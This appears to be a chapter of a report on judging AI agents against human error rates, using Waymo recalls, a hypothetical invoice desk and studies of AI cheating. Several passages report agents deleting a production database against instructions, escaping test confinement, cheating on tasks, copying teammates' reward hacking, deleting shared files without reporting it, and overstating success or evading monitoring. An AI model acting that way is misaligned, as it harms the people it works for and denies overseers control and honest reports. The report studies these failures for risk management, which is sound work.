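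The rates at which pairs of models fail together don't determine how often the whole group fails together. Suppose three models each fail on half of all problems, and any two of them fail together on a quarter, as they would if their failures were unrelated. All three could still fail together on anywhere from none of the problems to a quarter of them. This rate matters because it limits the accuracy of any system that picks one of the models' answers, whether by a vote or by passing hard cases to a stronger model.

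The rate is based on only 17 problems that every model failed, and Chen gives a range of 3.0% to 8.1%. The true rate could be lower, because a faulty answer key would also make every model look wrong at once. The strongest models released since then would presumably solve some of the 17. But every model also failed on 7.9% of programming tasks, which were checked by running the code.

### One fault in every car

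Waymo has had a low crash rate, but it has also had faults that every car in its fleet shared. The clearest example concerns school buses, which American drivers must not pass while the red lights are flashing. Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

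A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how Waymo's cars predicted the behaviour of other road users, and it reached most of the fleet in mid-September. After the update, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were blocking it and drove on while its lights were still flashing. The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo found the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions, so the fault did not appear in its crash figures.

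The violations continued after the fix. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the Austin school district documented 19 incidents, and its lawyer complained that five came after Waymo's 5 November letter reassuring the district about its software updates. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update.

A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. This is weaker evidence against the fix than it sounds, because the faulty release was widely used for only about two months before the fix, the period afterwards was much longer, and nobody has published how many school buses the cars met. Waymo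 says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026), and the inquiry has made no finding against the company.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Three human drivers might have made the same mistake, but the rest of the state's drivers wouldn't necessarily share their weakness. California's motor vehicle department treated the mistake as a problem with the whole Waymo fleet and barred it from the state's freeways on 11 November.

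Waymo had already tried to correct the problem before the November ban. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the company paused freeway rides in May, described more than a dozen such incursions in a June recall report, and later resumed service. After the ban, Waymo filed another recall for closed lanes, and *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* (The Machine Record) reports that the remedy was still in development. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a separate recall in May, which covered cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads.

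An outside event can also make many agents fail at once. Waymo cars stopped at intersections during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, an episode that *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) mentions among the company's problems. Waymo said at the time that its software could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but that cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm. Each request was reasonable, but Waymo said the blackout produced too many at once for staff to answer promptly.

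A single crash can have consequences for a whole fleet of self-driving cars, as it did at Cruise. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, and in November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. All of them had the same rule for what to do after a collision, so the crash revealed a danger in the whole fleet, though a crash rate would count it as only one crash. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business about a year later.

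### Agents that can change other systems

A single AI agent can cause widespread damage if one action can affect thousands of records. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2025 incident in which the coding company Replit's AI agent deleted a customer's production database, the live data a business runs on, despite instructions not to. An error log could record the deletion as one mistake. The instructions didn't prevent it because the agent still had the access needed to run the command.

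In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute published accounts of security tests in which agents got past their intended confinement or used an available network connection to affect real systems outside the test. Pan and colleagues cite these accounts as a warning. The developers had reduced or disabled some ordinary safeguards, so these cases are weak evidence of how often a normal office agent would do the same. But they show that a company can't assume that a test will stay contained, and that an agent's mistake may harm someone else's computers.

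### The year that dominates the average

Suppose many of the invoice desk's suppliers use the same billing software, and an update adds a box to its invoice template. The agent misreads the number in the new box as the supplier's bank account. It makes 400 payments averaging $50,000 before anybody notices, sending $20 million to the wrong accounts, and the company recovers none of it. At 30 seconds per invoice, one copy of the agent could process these invoices in less than three and a half hours, while a clerk would need about 67 hours.

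The agent's advantage in expected loss was $375,800 a year, from a pilot in which nothing like this happened. The advantage disappears if the yearly chance of the $20 million loss is above:

$375,800 ÷ $20,000,000 = 1.9%

One clean pilot year rules out only a yearly chance above 95% of a failure that strikes many tasks at once, at the usual confidence level. Ruling out a chance above 1.9% would take about 160 clean years. The pilot's 100,000 invoices don't count as 100,000 separate tests, because this failure occurs only when a template changes. If the pilot included 20 template changes, it rules out only a failure rate above about 14% per change. Deliberately testing several thousand altered templates would narrow the range of possible rates, but only for this fault.

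Statisticians call losses heavy-tailed when rare, very large ones make up much of the average. Suppose that each time a loss doubles in size, it becomes half as likely. Losses of $10 million to $20 million would then add as much to the yearly average as losses of $50,000 to $100,000, because they are 200 times as large and 200 times as rare. The true average depends on how large a loss can get, which a record of ordinary losses doesn't show. Most companies that keep such a record will calculate an average that is too low, until a very large loss makes it far too high.

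Because of this, risk managers also look at the average loss in the worst 1% of years, often called expected shortfall. The table compares it with the ordinary average for several assumed chances of the template failure. It treats other severe errors as independent and the cost of smaller errors as fixed:

| | Yearly chance of the $20 million loss | Expected loss per year | Average loss in the worst 1% of years | Chance of ten years without it |
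|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 0% | $665,000 | $1.1 million | 100% |
| Agent | 0% | $289,200 | $0.6 million | 100% |
| Agent | 0.5% | $389,200 | $10.5 million | 95% |
| Agent | 2% | $689,200 | $20.4 million | 82% |
| Agent | 5% | $1,289,200 | $20.4 million | 60% |

At a 2% chance of such a failure, the agent is slightly worse than the clerks on average, but the company would probably go ten years believing that it saved $375,800 a year. At 0.5%, the agent loses less money on average, but its worst years are about nine times as bad as the clerks' worst years. A large company might reasonably accept that risk, but a small one that couldn't survive a $20 million loss should refuse it, whatever the average loss.

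To calculate expected shortfall, the company needs the chance of the disaster, and nobody has the data to tell whether that is 0.5% or 5%. The calculation does show how much depends on the company's guess at that chance.

### People share faults too

The table's 0% for the clerks is too low, because people who work together have the same training, managers and guidance, and get tired at the same time of year. If the finance director circulates the wrong tax rule, all ten clerks will apply it. A fraudster who has copied a supplier's letterhead can send every clerk a convincing request to change the supplier's bank details.

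A school bus in Austin provides a good example. On 12 January 2026, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and sent a remote assistant the question of whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, a person in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the same bus. The incident came after Waymo's software fix but had a different immediate cause, a human error. (NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents.)

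The 1.9% threshold therefore applies to the difference between the agent's yearly chance of a $20 million loss and the clerks'. If the clerks have a 1% chance of losing that much to a well-planned fraud, the agent's chance could be as high as 2.9% before its advantage disappears. A company should estimate the worst plausible year for its present staff before rejecting an agent over the risk of a bad year.

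Ten clerks usually differ from one another more than ten copies of an agent do. One clerk may remember that the supplier changed banks last spring, or find the new template odd enough to phone and check. Once that clerk raises the alarm, the others stop. Identical copies of an agent lack this variety, and they work fast enough to finish the damage before a supplier complains about a missing payment.

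Software is easier to correct than a human workforce once someone has found the fault. Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars in 12 days, while no one could retrain 3,000 drivers that quickly or be sure they would all remember what they learned. At the invoice desk, every copy of a corrected agent would read the new template properly from the next morning. A working fix makes repeated losses from the same cause less likely, but it doesn't recover the money already lost, and some fixes fail, as the one for the closed freeway lanes did.

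### Capping a loss that nobody can estimate

If a company can't estimate the chance of a disaster, it can limit the size. For wrong payments, the largest loss is roughly:

maximum loss = daily payment limit × days until someone notices

Suppose the bank limits the agent to $100,000 a day in total payments to accounts the company has never paid before, and a clerk checks all such payments within three days. The template failure could then cost at most $300,000. That is less than the agent's yearly advantage of $375,800, so the agent would stay ahead even if the failure happened once a year, and the company no longer needs to know whether the chance is 0.5% or 5%.

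Under the limit, genuine first payments above $100,000 a day must wait for a clerk, and the company should subtract the cost of that delay from the agent's advantage. The limit doesn't apply if the agent mixes up existing suppliers and pays one with another's money, because no account is new. Money sent to a known supplier is usually easier to recover, but a second, higher limit on total daily payments would be sensible.

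Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's but restricting its authority like that of an untrusted service account (a login that software uses). They want the rules turned into permissions and checks that the agent can't waive. An instruction not to exceed $100,000 would fail exactly when the agent misunderstands its instructions. They also list circuit breakers, which could automatically stop all payments at the desk if more than a handful of suppliers' bank details changed in one day.

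Making actions reversible helps in a similar way. The company can hold each payment for a day before the bank releases it, and keep backups of its records where the agent can't delete them. The hold only helps if somebody checks the payments during that day, because otherwise it just delays the loss.

Using different models reduces risk less than it might seem to, because each model is another possible source of disaster. If two models each handle half of a company's invoices, and each has a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million failure, the expected loss is $200,000 a year. That is the same as for one model with a 1% chance of a $20 million failure. But with two models, the company loses the full $20 million only if both fail in the same year, which would happen once in 10,000 years if their failures were independent, and more often if they share faults.

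A second model is also a weak check on the first. In the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, a second agent using the same model succeeded in only 8% of the missions the first had failed, and one using another vendor's model succeeded in 13%. The second agent was told to continue the work rather than review it, so a dedicated reviewer might do better. But an ordinary program that compares every account number with the supplier's file would probably catch far more template errors than another language model, because the program doesn't read the template.

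Staged release limits the damage from a new version. If the company gives a new agent 5% of its invoices for the first month, a fault that would have cost $20 million across the whole desk costs about $1 million. This works only if the fault becomes apparent during that month. Waymo's faulty release was already on most of its cars by the time of the first known school bus violation. Staged release also doesn't protect against an outside trigger that arrives once every copy is in use, such as a power cut or an update to a supplier's billing software.

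For those cases, somebody needs to be able to stop all the copies at once. Sierra Daily News reports that updated California regulations let local emergency officials close an area to driverless cars, which means cars inside must leave and no more may enter. The invoice desk's equivalent is a switch at the bank that suspends the agent's payments. At least two people should know how to use it, and they should practise on an ordinary day, with the clerks ready to take over the urgent invoices.

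## Changes in task mix and model after deployment

The agent makes 29% more errors than the clerks, but this result applies to one version of the agent, ten particular clerks and a workload that is 90% routine invoices. All three will probably change once the agent is in regular use. The clerks' error rate can nearly double even if none of them gets worse, and the agent's can more than double with no change to its software.

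### When the agent takes the easy work

Companies tend to give an agent the work it does best. Suppose the desk gives the agent all 60,000 routine invoices and leaves the 40,000 exceptions with the clerks. The error rate within each class stays as it was:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 2,200 errors in 100,000 invoices (2.2%) | 1,600 errors in 40,000 (4%) |
| Agent | None processed | 720 errors in 60,000 (1.2%) |
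| Whole desk | 2,200 errors | 2,320 errors |

In next year's totals, the agent will have made 70% fewer errors per invoice than the clerks, who now handle only the exceptions. But the desk will have made 120 more errors than before, because the clerks would have got only 1% of the routine invoices wrong, and the agent gets more wrong than that. A manager who trusts the totals might give the agent the exceptions too, which would add another 800 errors.

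Delegating tasks to an AI agent can also change how well people do the work they keep. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment with 647 customer service workers on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao in August 2024. One group supervised an AI agent on standard enquiries, about 6% of all chats, and handled the rest themselves. The control group handled all of their chats themselves. On non-standard chats, the workers with an agent got ratings 0.09 points higher on a five-point scale and finished 1.8% faster, apparently because they switched between chats less often. Ratings on the standard chats fell by 0.41 points, although customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem.

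The agent finished only 35% of its 11,069 chats alone, and people took over the rest. When software passed a chat to a worker because the customer seemed frustrated, the customer was 6 percentage points more likely to return within a week than after a similar chat that a person had handled from the start. That figure probably overstates how much the agent contributed, because the comparison chats weren't chosen for having a frustrated customer. But a log that assigns each chat to whoever finished it would count all of these failures against the workers.

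### A wider remit and new kinds of work

After a good first year, the manager may send the agent more exceptions. If exceptions come to make up half its work, its error rate will rise from 1.68% to 3.6%, and somebody will probably suspect that an update caused the increase. Clerks would have an error rate of 2.5% on the same mix. The agent would then make 44% more errors than the clerks, up from 29% more, because it compares worst with them on exceptions.

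An agent's responsibilities also widen when people supervise it less. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises a study by the AI developer Anthropic of how people use its coding agent. Experienced users approved fewer steps individually but interrupted more often when something looked wrong. The longest stretches of unsupervised work grew to more than 40 minutes.

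Anthropic has also made a more autonomous "auto mode" the default on several plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users were approving 97% of the agent's permission requests, and that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure Anthropic tested. That is believable if most reviewers were approving out of habit. A customer whose reviewers were more careful could still lose a useful check, and should measure the error rate again before accepting the new default.

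When work gets cheaper, people also request things that nobody would have paid for before. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. At the invoice desk, the company might let suppliers bill for every delivery instead of once a month, or ask the agent to read contracts. It has no error rate on contracts for either the agent or its human workers, so it can't use the invoice comparison to justify giving the agent contracts to read.

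More work can raise the total harm even if each task becomes safer. The agent's expected loss is about $2.89 per invoice, against $6.65 for the clerks, so the desk would be back to its old total loss if the number of invoices grew 2.3-fold. Waymo answers a similar objection about driverless taxis by saying that total driving would have to increase by more than 80% before crashes rose. That would be right if the extra miles were as dangerous as human driving. At Waymo's own rate of injury crashes, it would take about 4.6 extra miles for every human mile replaced:

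extra miles per mile replaced = (human rate − Waymo rate) ÷ Waymo rate

If a trip replaces no human driving at all, though, even a very safe car adds some risk.

### Whether people lose skill

People who hand part of their work to AI may get worse at it, which would change the human error rate that agents are compared with. Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks suspicious growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. In the three months before the software arrived, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without the software. The study wasn't randomised, so differences between the patients in the two periods could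 explain some of the fall.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such effect. It followed 13 doctors through three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients in the first phase and 27.2% in the last. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their rate in the last phase was not significantly higher than in the first.

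The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall from 28% to 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The Norwegian trial makes a large loss of skill less likely but does not rule it out. Both studies covered months of exposure to AI, so they are weak evidence about what happens to people who stop practising for years.

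*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites research on airline pilots, whose manual flying skills survived automation largely intact, while their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next declined more. A clerk needs similar abilities to handle an exception or take over when the agent fails. Clerks who still handle exceptions will keep practising these abilities, but those who only approve the agent's payments may not.

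New staff failing to learn the work is probably a bigger worry than experienced staff forgetting it. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes a randomised study in which 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had AI help scored about 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those who didn't. The review also mentions customer support workers who kept part of their productivity gains when their AI system was down, so the effect isn't universal. At the invoice desk, recruits usually learn on routine invoices, and if the agent takes all of those, the next recruits will start on disputes. The human error rate could then rise as experienced clerks leave, even if none of them forgets anything.

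A small rise in the human error rate could reverse the comparison. If the clerks' error rate on routine invoices rose from 1% to 1.5%, the agent's unchanged rate of 1.2% would go from 20% higher than theirs to 20% lower. The company should therefore keep two human baselines. The clerks' original rate shows whether the work has improved since the agent arrived, and their current rate shows what would happen if the company switched the agent off. With only the current rate, the agent could appear to improve just because the clerks were out of practice.

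### Uncertainty about future work

Engineers call the expected distribution of demands on a system its operational profile. For the pilot, the profile was 90% routine invoices and 10% exceptions. An overall error rate is only as reliable as the profile behind it:

agent's error rate = 1.2% + 4.8% × share of exceptions

A profile estimated from a short log is uncertain. If 10 of the first 100 invoices at a new branch are exceptions, the true share could plausibly be between 5% and 18%, and the agent's expected error rate between 1.4% and 2.0%. A log of 100,000 invoices removes nearly all of that uncertainty about last year, but the company can't learn from it what next year's invoices will be like.

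Suppose the company thinks exceptions could make up 5% to 35% of future work. The agent's error rate could then be anywhere from 1.44% to 2.88%, so "1.68%" is far too precise. The clerks' error rate on the same mixes would range from 1.15% to 2.05%, so the agent would make between 25% and 40% more errors than they would. Because this ratio varies less than the agent's error rate, a vendor can be fairly confident about the ratio while knowing little about the error rate a customer will experience.

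In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to three AI models that read chemical safety pages and voted on which hazard warnings applied. They assumed that 20% of substances would have one warning and the rest several, and estimated that the voting system would fail on 3.6% to 6.2% of substances. When they let the share with one warning vary between 5% and 35%, the estimated range widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points.

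Most of the uncertainty in that experiment came from the tests rather than the profile. The researchers tested only nine substances, ten times each per model, and their main calculation treated every run as independent. When they counted each substance once, the estimated range became 4.8% to 41%. In a small pilot, testing a wider variety of cases will usually narrow the estimated range more than improving the workload forecast.

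### Evidence belongs to a version

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and filed no report.

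OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, whose report is dated six days earlier than Neon's, in 18.6%. The test had only 25 scenarios, so the gap between the two Gemini 4 models is equivalent to fewer than three scenarios and may partly reflect which ones Gray Swan chose. The gap between Neon and 3.8 Flash is equivalent to nearly 14 scenarios and is much harder to dismiss. The test has no human comparison group, but it does show that an error rate needs to be tied to a specific model, not just to "Gemini". If a company switches to a cheaper model from the same developer, the new model may behave very differently.

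An agent's behavior depends on its instructions as well as its model. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Warnings against cheating, with explicit penalties, lowered the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more when warned, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test system. Each model had only 23 runs per set of instructions, so chance may explain some of the increases. Even so, a company can't assume that a new instruction will affect its agent the same way it affected another.

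The same model can also behave differently in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing a teammate's work. Among those that saw a teammate cheat and have the work accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, a third still cheated. These rates don't transfer to invoices, but a company that tests one agent and then runs ten with shared notes is running a different system from the one it tested.

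Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to a model, prompt, policy, tool or workflow and retesting the parts it affects. They would treat an agent that changes itself, by learning from its own experience, as a new version each time it keeps a change. The company doesn't have to start again from nothing, however:

| What changes | What usually carries over | What needs retesting |
|---|---|---|
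| Model | Clerks' error rates, definitions and costs of errors, test invoices, the bank's payment limit | All the agent's error rates, and how many of its errors reviewers catch |
| Instructions | The same, plus older results as a rough guide | Every class the instructions affect, a sample of the others, and forbidden actions |
| A tool | Error rates on invoices that don't involve the tool | Invoices that do, and whether the agent misuses the new access |
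| Amount of supervision | The agent's error rate before review | The rate of errors that reach the bank |

The most efficient retest runs the old and new versions on the same invoices. Suppose the old version gets 120 of 2,000 exceptions wrong and the new one gets 100 wrong, 60 of which the old one also got wrong. The new version has fixed 60 errors and introduced 40. The overall improvement has a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The 40 new errors still deserve a close look, because one of them might be a payment to a fraudster. A test of 2,000 invoices is far too small to measure the rate of severe errors, so the company should also rerun its special test of changed bank details.

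Older results can sometimes count towards the new version's record. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes statistical methods for judging changed driving software partly by its record before the change, provided there are grounds to expect an improvement. Developers can easily misjudge this. Waymo presumably expected its August 2025 release to be an improvement, but some of its cars then began to drive past stopped school buses. The paper also describes a more cautious approach of releasing software in stages and expanding its use as safe operation accumulates. At the desk, the company could give old results less weight for common errors and none for severe ones.

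### New cities and freeways

Waymo's expansion suggests that an AI system's own error rate tends to change less with a new workload than its advantage over humans does. Waymo publishes a separate comparison for each city where it has driven enough miles. Its reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Most of that variation comes from the human benchmark, which is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo's own rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles in every city.

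Waymo's own crash rate is therefore a better predictor of its safety in a new city than its percentage reduction relative to human drivers. In a city where human drivers had 1.5 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's average rate of 0.67 would be a 55% reduction, well below its overall 82%. Even this prediction assumes that the new city's streets and weather resemble those of the cities where Waymo's average was measured.

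Waymo can check the prediction sooner for common outcomes than for rare ones. By June 2026 it had driven only 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, but that was enough to check injury crashes. It had about 7, while human drivers would have been expected to have 56. Waymo also lists a 100% reduction in serious injuries there, but 8.6 million miles is too few to confirm it. Human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over that distance, and a fleet no safer than they are would have had none about 15% of the time.

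Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them, and it plans to report them separately once it has driven enough. That is the right way to treat a new kind of work. Waymo's record on city streets was excellent, but it couldn't show how the cars would handle the closed freeway lanes that led to California's ban in November.

### Keeping the comparison current

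To keep the invoice desk's comparison up to date, the company can log each invoice's class, the version of the agent and its instructions, who received the invoice first, and whether anyone else had to finish it. Each month, it can recalculate the standardised comparison for the current mix of work. The log provides that mix with almost no extra effort, but the error rates still depend on audits and will change more slowly.

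The company also needs live data on the clerks' error rate. After the agent takes over routine invoices, the company can still send a random 5% of them to clerks. Out of 60,000 invoices a year, that is 3,000, or about 300 hours of work. At a 1% error rate, an audit of the sample would find about 30 errors, with a 95% interval of 0.67% to 1.43% for the true rate. That is enough to detect a doubling of the clerks' error rate, but the audit could easily miss a rise from 1% to 1.2%. The sample would also give new clerks some routine invoices to learn on. Clerks may take extra care if they notice that these invoices are a test, so the company can mix them with the ones the agent hands back.

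Alibaba gave the agent to all workers the day after the Taobao experiment ended, which left no control group. If ratings changed later, the company couldn't easily tell whether the cause was the agent, the workers or the customers. Keeping even a few workers in the control group would have helped.

The agent's conduct also needs regular checks, because an agent can break a rule and still make the correct payment. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, searched 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents overstating their success in about 2% and evading monitoring in about another 2%. An automated monitor makes such a search practical but will miss some cases, so the UK AI Security Institute treats its own monitor's counts of cheating as lower bounds. If the desk replaces its monitor and its agent in the same month, it should also run the old monitor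 on some of the new records. Otherwise it won't know which replacement changed the count.

The company should decide before launch what will trigger a retest. The triggers should include any change of version, a new kind of invoice that reaches 1% of the work, a sharp rise in the number of invoices the agent hands back, and a share of exceptions outside the tested range. The most useful trigger is the point at which the agent would start making more errors than the clerks. For an agent with a 0.8% error rate on routine invoices, that might be when exceptions exceed 9% of the work. A manager who knows this threshold can act when the share reaches 8%, months before an annual audit would reveal the problem.

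## Turning the comparison into a deployment decision

Even a fully corrected comparison of error rates isn't enough for the invoice company to decide whether to deploy an agent. The agent may be too dangerous to use even if it makes fewer errors than people, or worth using despite making slightly more if it saves enough time. The company first has to decide which claim it needs to establish.

### Better, not much worse, or safe enough

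"Better than people" means that the agent's error rate is lower than theirs, by more than luck could explain. "Not much worse than people" means that any increase in errors is small enough to accept in return for some other benefit, such as speed. Statisticians call the two tests superiority and non-inferiority. Both start from the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the error rates:

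difference = agent's error rate − human error rate

superiority: the upper limit of the interval is below 0

non-inferiority: the upper limit of the interval is below the margin

The non-inferiority margin, set in advance, is how much worse a new method can be than the one it is compared with and still be accepted. Drug companies use non-inferiority tests when a new medicine is easier to take than the old one and only has to work about as well.

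"Safe enough" is a different claim from "safer than people" because it depends on how much harm is tolerable. If a company's clerks lose $1 million a year to fraud, an agent that loses $900,000 is better than the clerks but probably still not good enough.

On routine invoices, the audit found 60 errors in 6,000 for the clerks (1%) and 108 in 9,000 for the agent (1.2%). With a margin of 0.5 percentage points, the verdict depends on how many invoices the company audits, even if the two error rates stay the same:

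| Invoices audited | 95% interval for the difference, in percentage points | Better than the clerks? | Not much worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 and 9,000 (the audit so far) | −0.14 to 0.54 | Not shown | Not shown |
| 10,000 each | −0.09 to 0.49 | Not shown | Yes |
| 50,000 each | 0.07 to 0.33 | No, it is worse | Yes |

With as much data as in the last row, the company would know both that the agent is worse than the clerks and that the difference is smaller than the maximum the company decided to tolerate. In the first row, a vendor could truthfully say that the audit found "no significant difference" on routine invoices, but there is too little data to show that the agent is within that limit.

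### Fixing the margin

A company should write down its margin, and the reasoning behind it, before the test. If it sees an upper limit of 0.54 before choosing the margin, it will be tempted to choose 0.6.

One way to calculate a margin is to ask how many extra errors the benefit would pay for. The agent would save 6 minutes on each of 60,000 routine invoices a year, or 6,000 hours, worth $180,000 at $30 an hour. The clerks' errors cost about $512 each on average, so the saving would pay for about 350 extra errors, or 0.59% of the invoices. The company rounds this down to 0.5 percentage points, or 300 errors a year. It should then ask some suppliers whether they would accept that many more errors, because they would bear some of them while the company keeps the saving. If they would accept only 150, the margin should be 0.25 percentage points.

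For an agent that is truly 0.2 points worse than the clerks, an 80% chance of passing the test requires about this many invoices on each side:

7.85 × (human rate × (1 − human rate) + agent rate × (1 − agent rate)) ÷ (margin − true difference)²

If the clerks' error rate is 1%, the agent's is 1.2%, and the margin is 0.5 percentage points, the comparison requires about 19,000 cases from each. If the agent's error rate were also 1%, it would require about 6,200 from each.

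Non-inferiority tests can go wrong in two ways that superiority tests mostly avoid. First, careless measurement can make the agent look closer to the clerks than it is. If the graders overlook half of all errors on both sides, the measured difference is half the real one. Second, small increases in the error rate can add up when the software changes often. If each new version only has to be no more than 0.5 percentage points worse than the last, four replacements could raise the error rate from 1% to 3% without failing a test. The company should compare every version with the clerks' original rate, not just with the previous version.

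### Safety cases and the law

Waymo judges whether its software is ready for release through a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It calls its published crash comparison "retrospective validation". New software has no crash record before its release, so the comparison can show only later whether the release decision was right.

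The main claim of a safety case for the invoice desk might be that the agent can pay routine invoices without unacceptable risk. Supporting claims would be that its error rate is within the margin, that severe errors are rare enough, that no single fault can cost more than a set amount, and that somebody can stop every copy of the agent within minutes. The error-rate comparison is evidence for the first supporting claim and part of the second. Trying to exceed the bank's payment limit would test the third, and practising a shutdown would test the fourth. The people who want to release the system usually write the safety case, so somebody with no stake in the project should look for ways each claim could be false.

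Lawmakers have so far written comparative standards for driving without putting a number on them. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles under which self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use should make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The first aim sets a stricter comparison than the second, which uses the status quo. A fleet that mostly replaced drunk drivers could make the roads safer without being as safe as a careful and competent driver. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

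The United Nations body that writes international vehicle rules has been more specific. Its 2020 regulation on automated lane keeping prohibits the system from causing collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. For cases where another car cuts in ahead, its guidance describes a competent and careful driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. These figures let engineers test software against that driver in a simulator, which they couldn't do with the phrase "careful and competent" alone. Negotiators have since drafted a broader regulation on automated driving and scheduled the final vote for June 2026. It would require manufacturers to present a safety case and monitor their vehicles in use.

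### Utah's prescription trial

Professional work has few comparable rules, so Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals is a useful test of how a government might handle the problem. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs a chatbot that can renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs. A patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. The chatbot then approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a doctor. The law normally reserves this decision for licensed professionals, but Utah agreed not to enforce the relevant rules against the company for 12 months. The trial began in January 2026.

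Doctronic's comparison didn't cover prescription refills. Its proposal, attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or chat. The software's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them, and the treatment plans agreed in 99.2%. Diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a blood pressure drug still suits somebody who has taken it for years. The study also measured agreement with clinicians rather than accuracy. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), company scientists wrote the study and no independent reviewer checked it. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the newspaper that Utah should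 have demanded data on refills before the launch.

The agreement has three phases. Doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, then every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it has gone, and then a sample of 5–10% each month. The agreement lists what the company must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no minimum score for any of these measures. The patient numbers are also small for judging rare harm. By the rule of three, 250 patients without a dangerous renewal show only that the rate is below 1.2%. If the software endangered one patient in 1,000, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no such case in the first phase.

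Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal for 72 of every 100 requests and referred the other 28 to a doctor. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. A second physician then reviewed those cases, and at least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time. Physicians considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious. In its *Healthcare AI* slides, the state told its medical board that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other.

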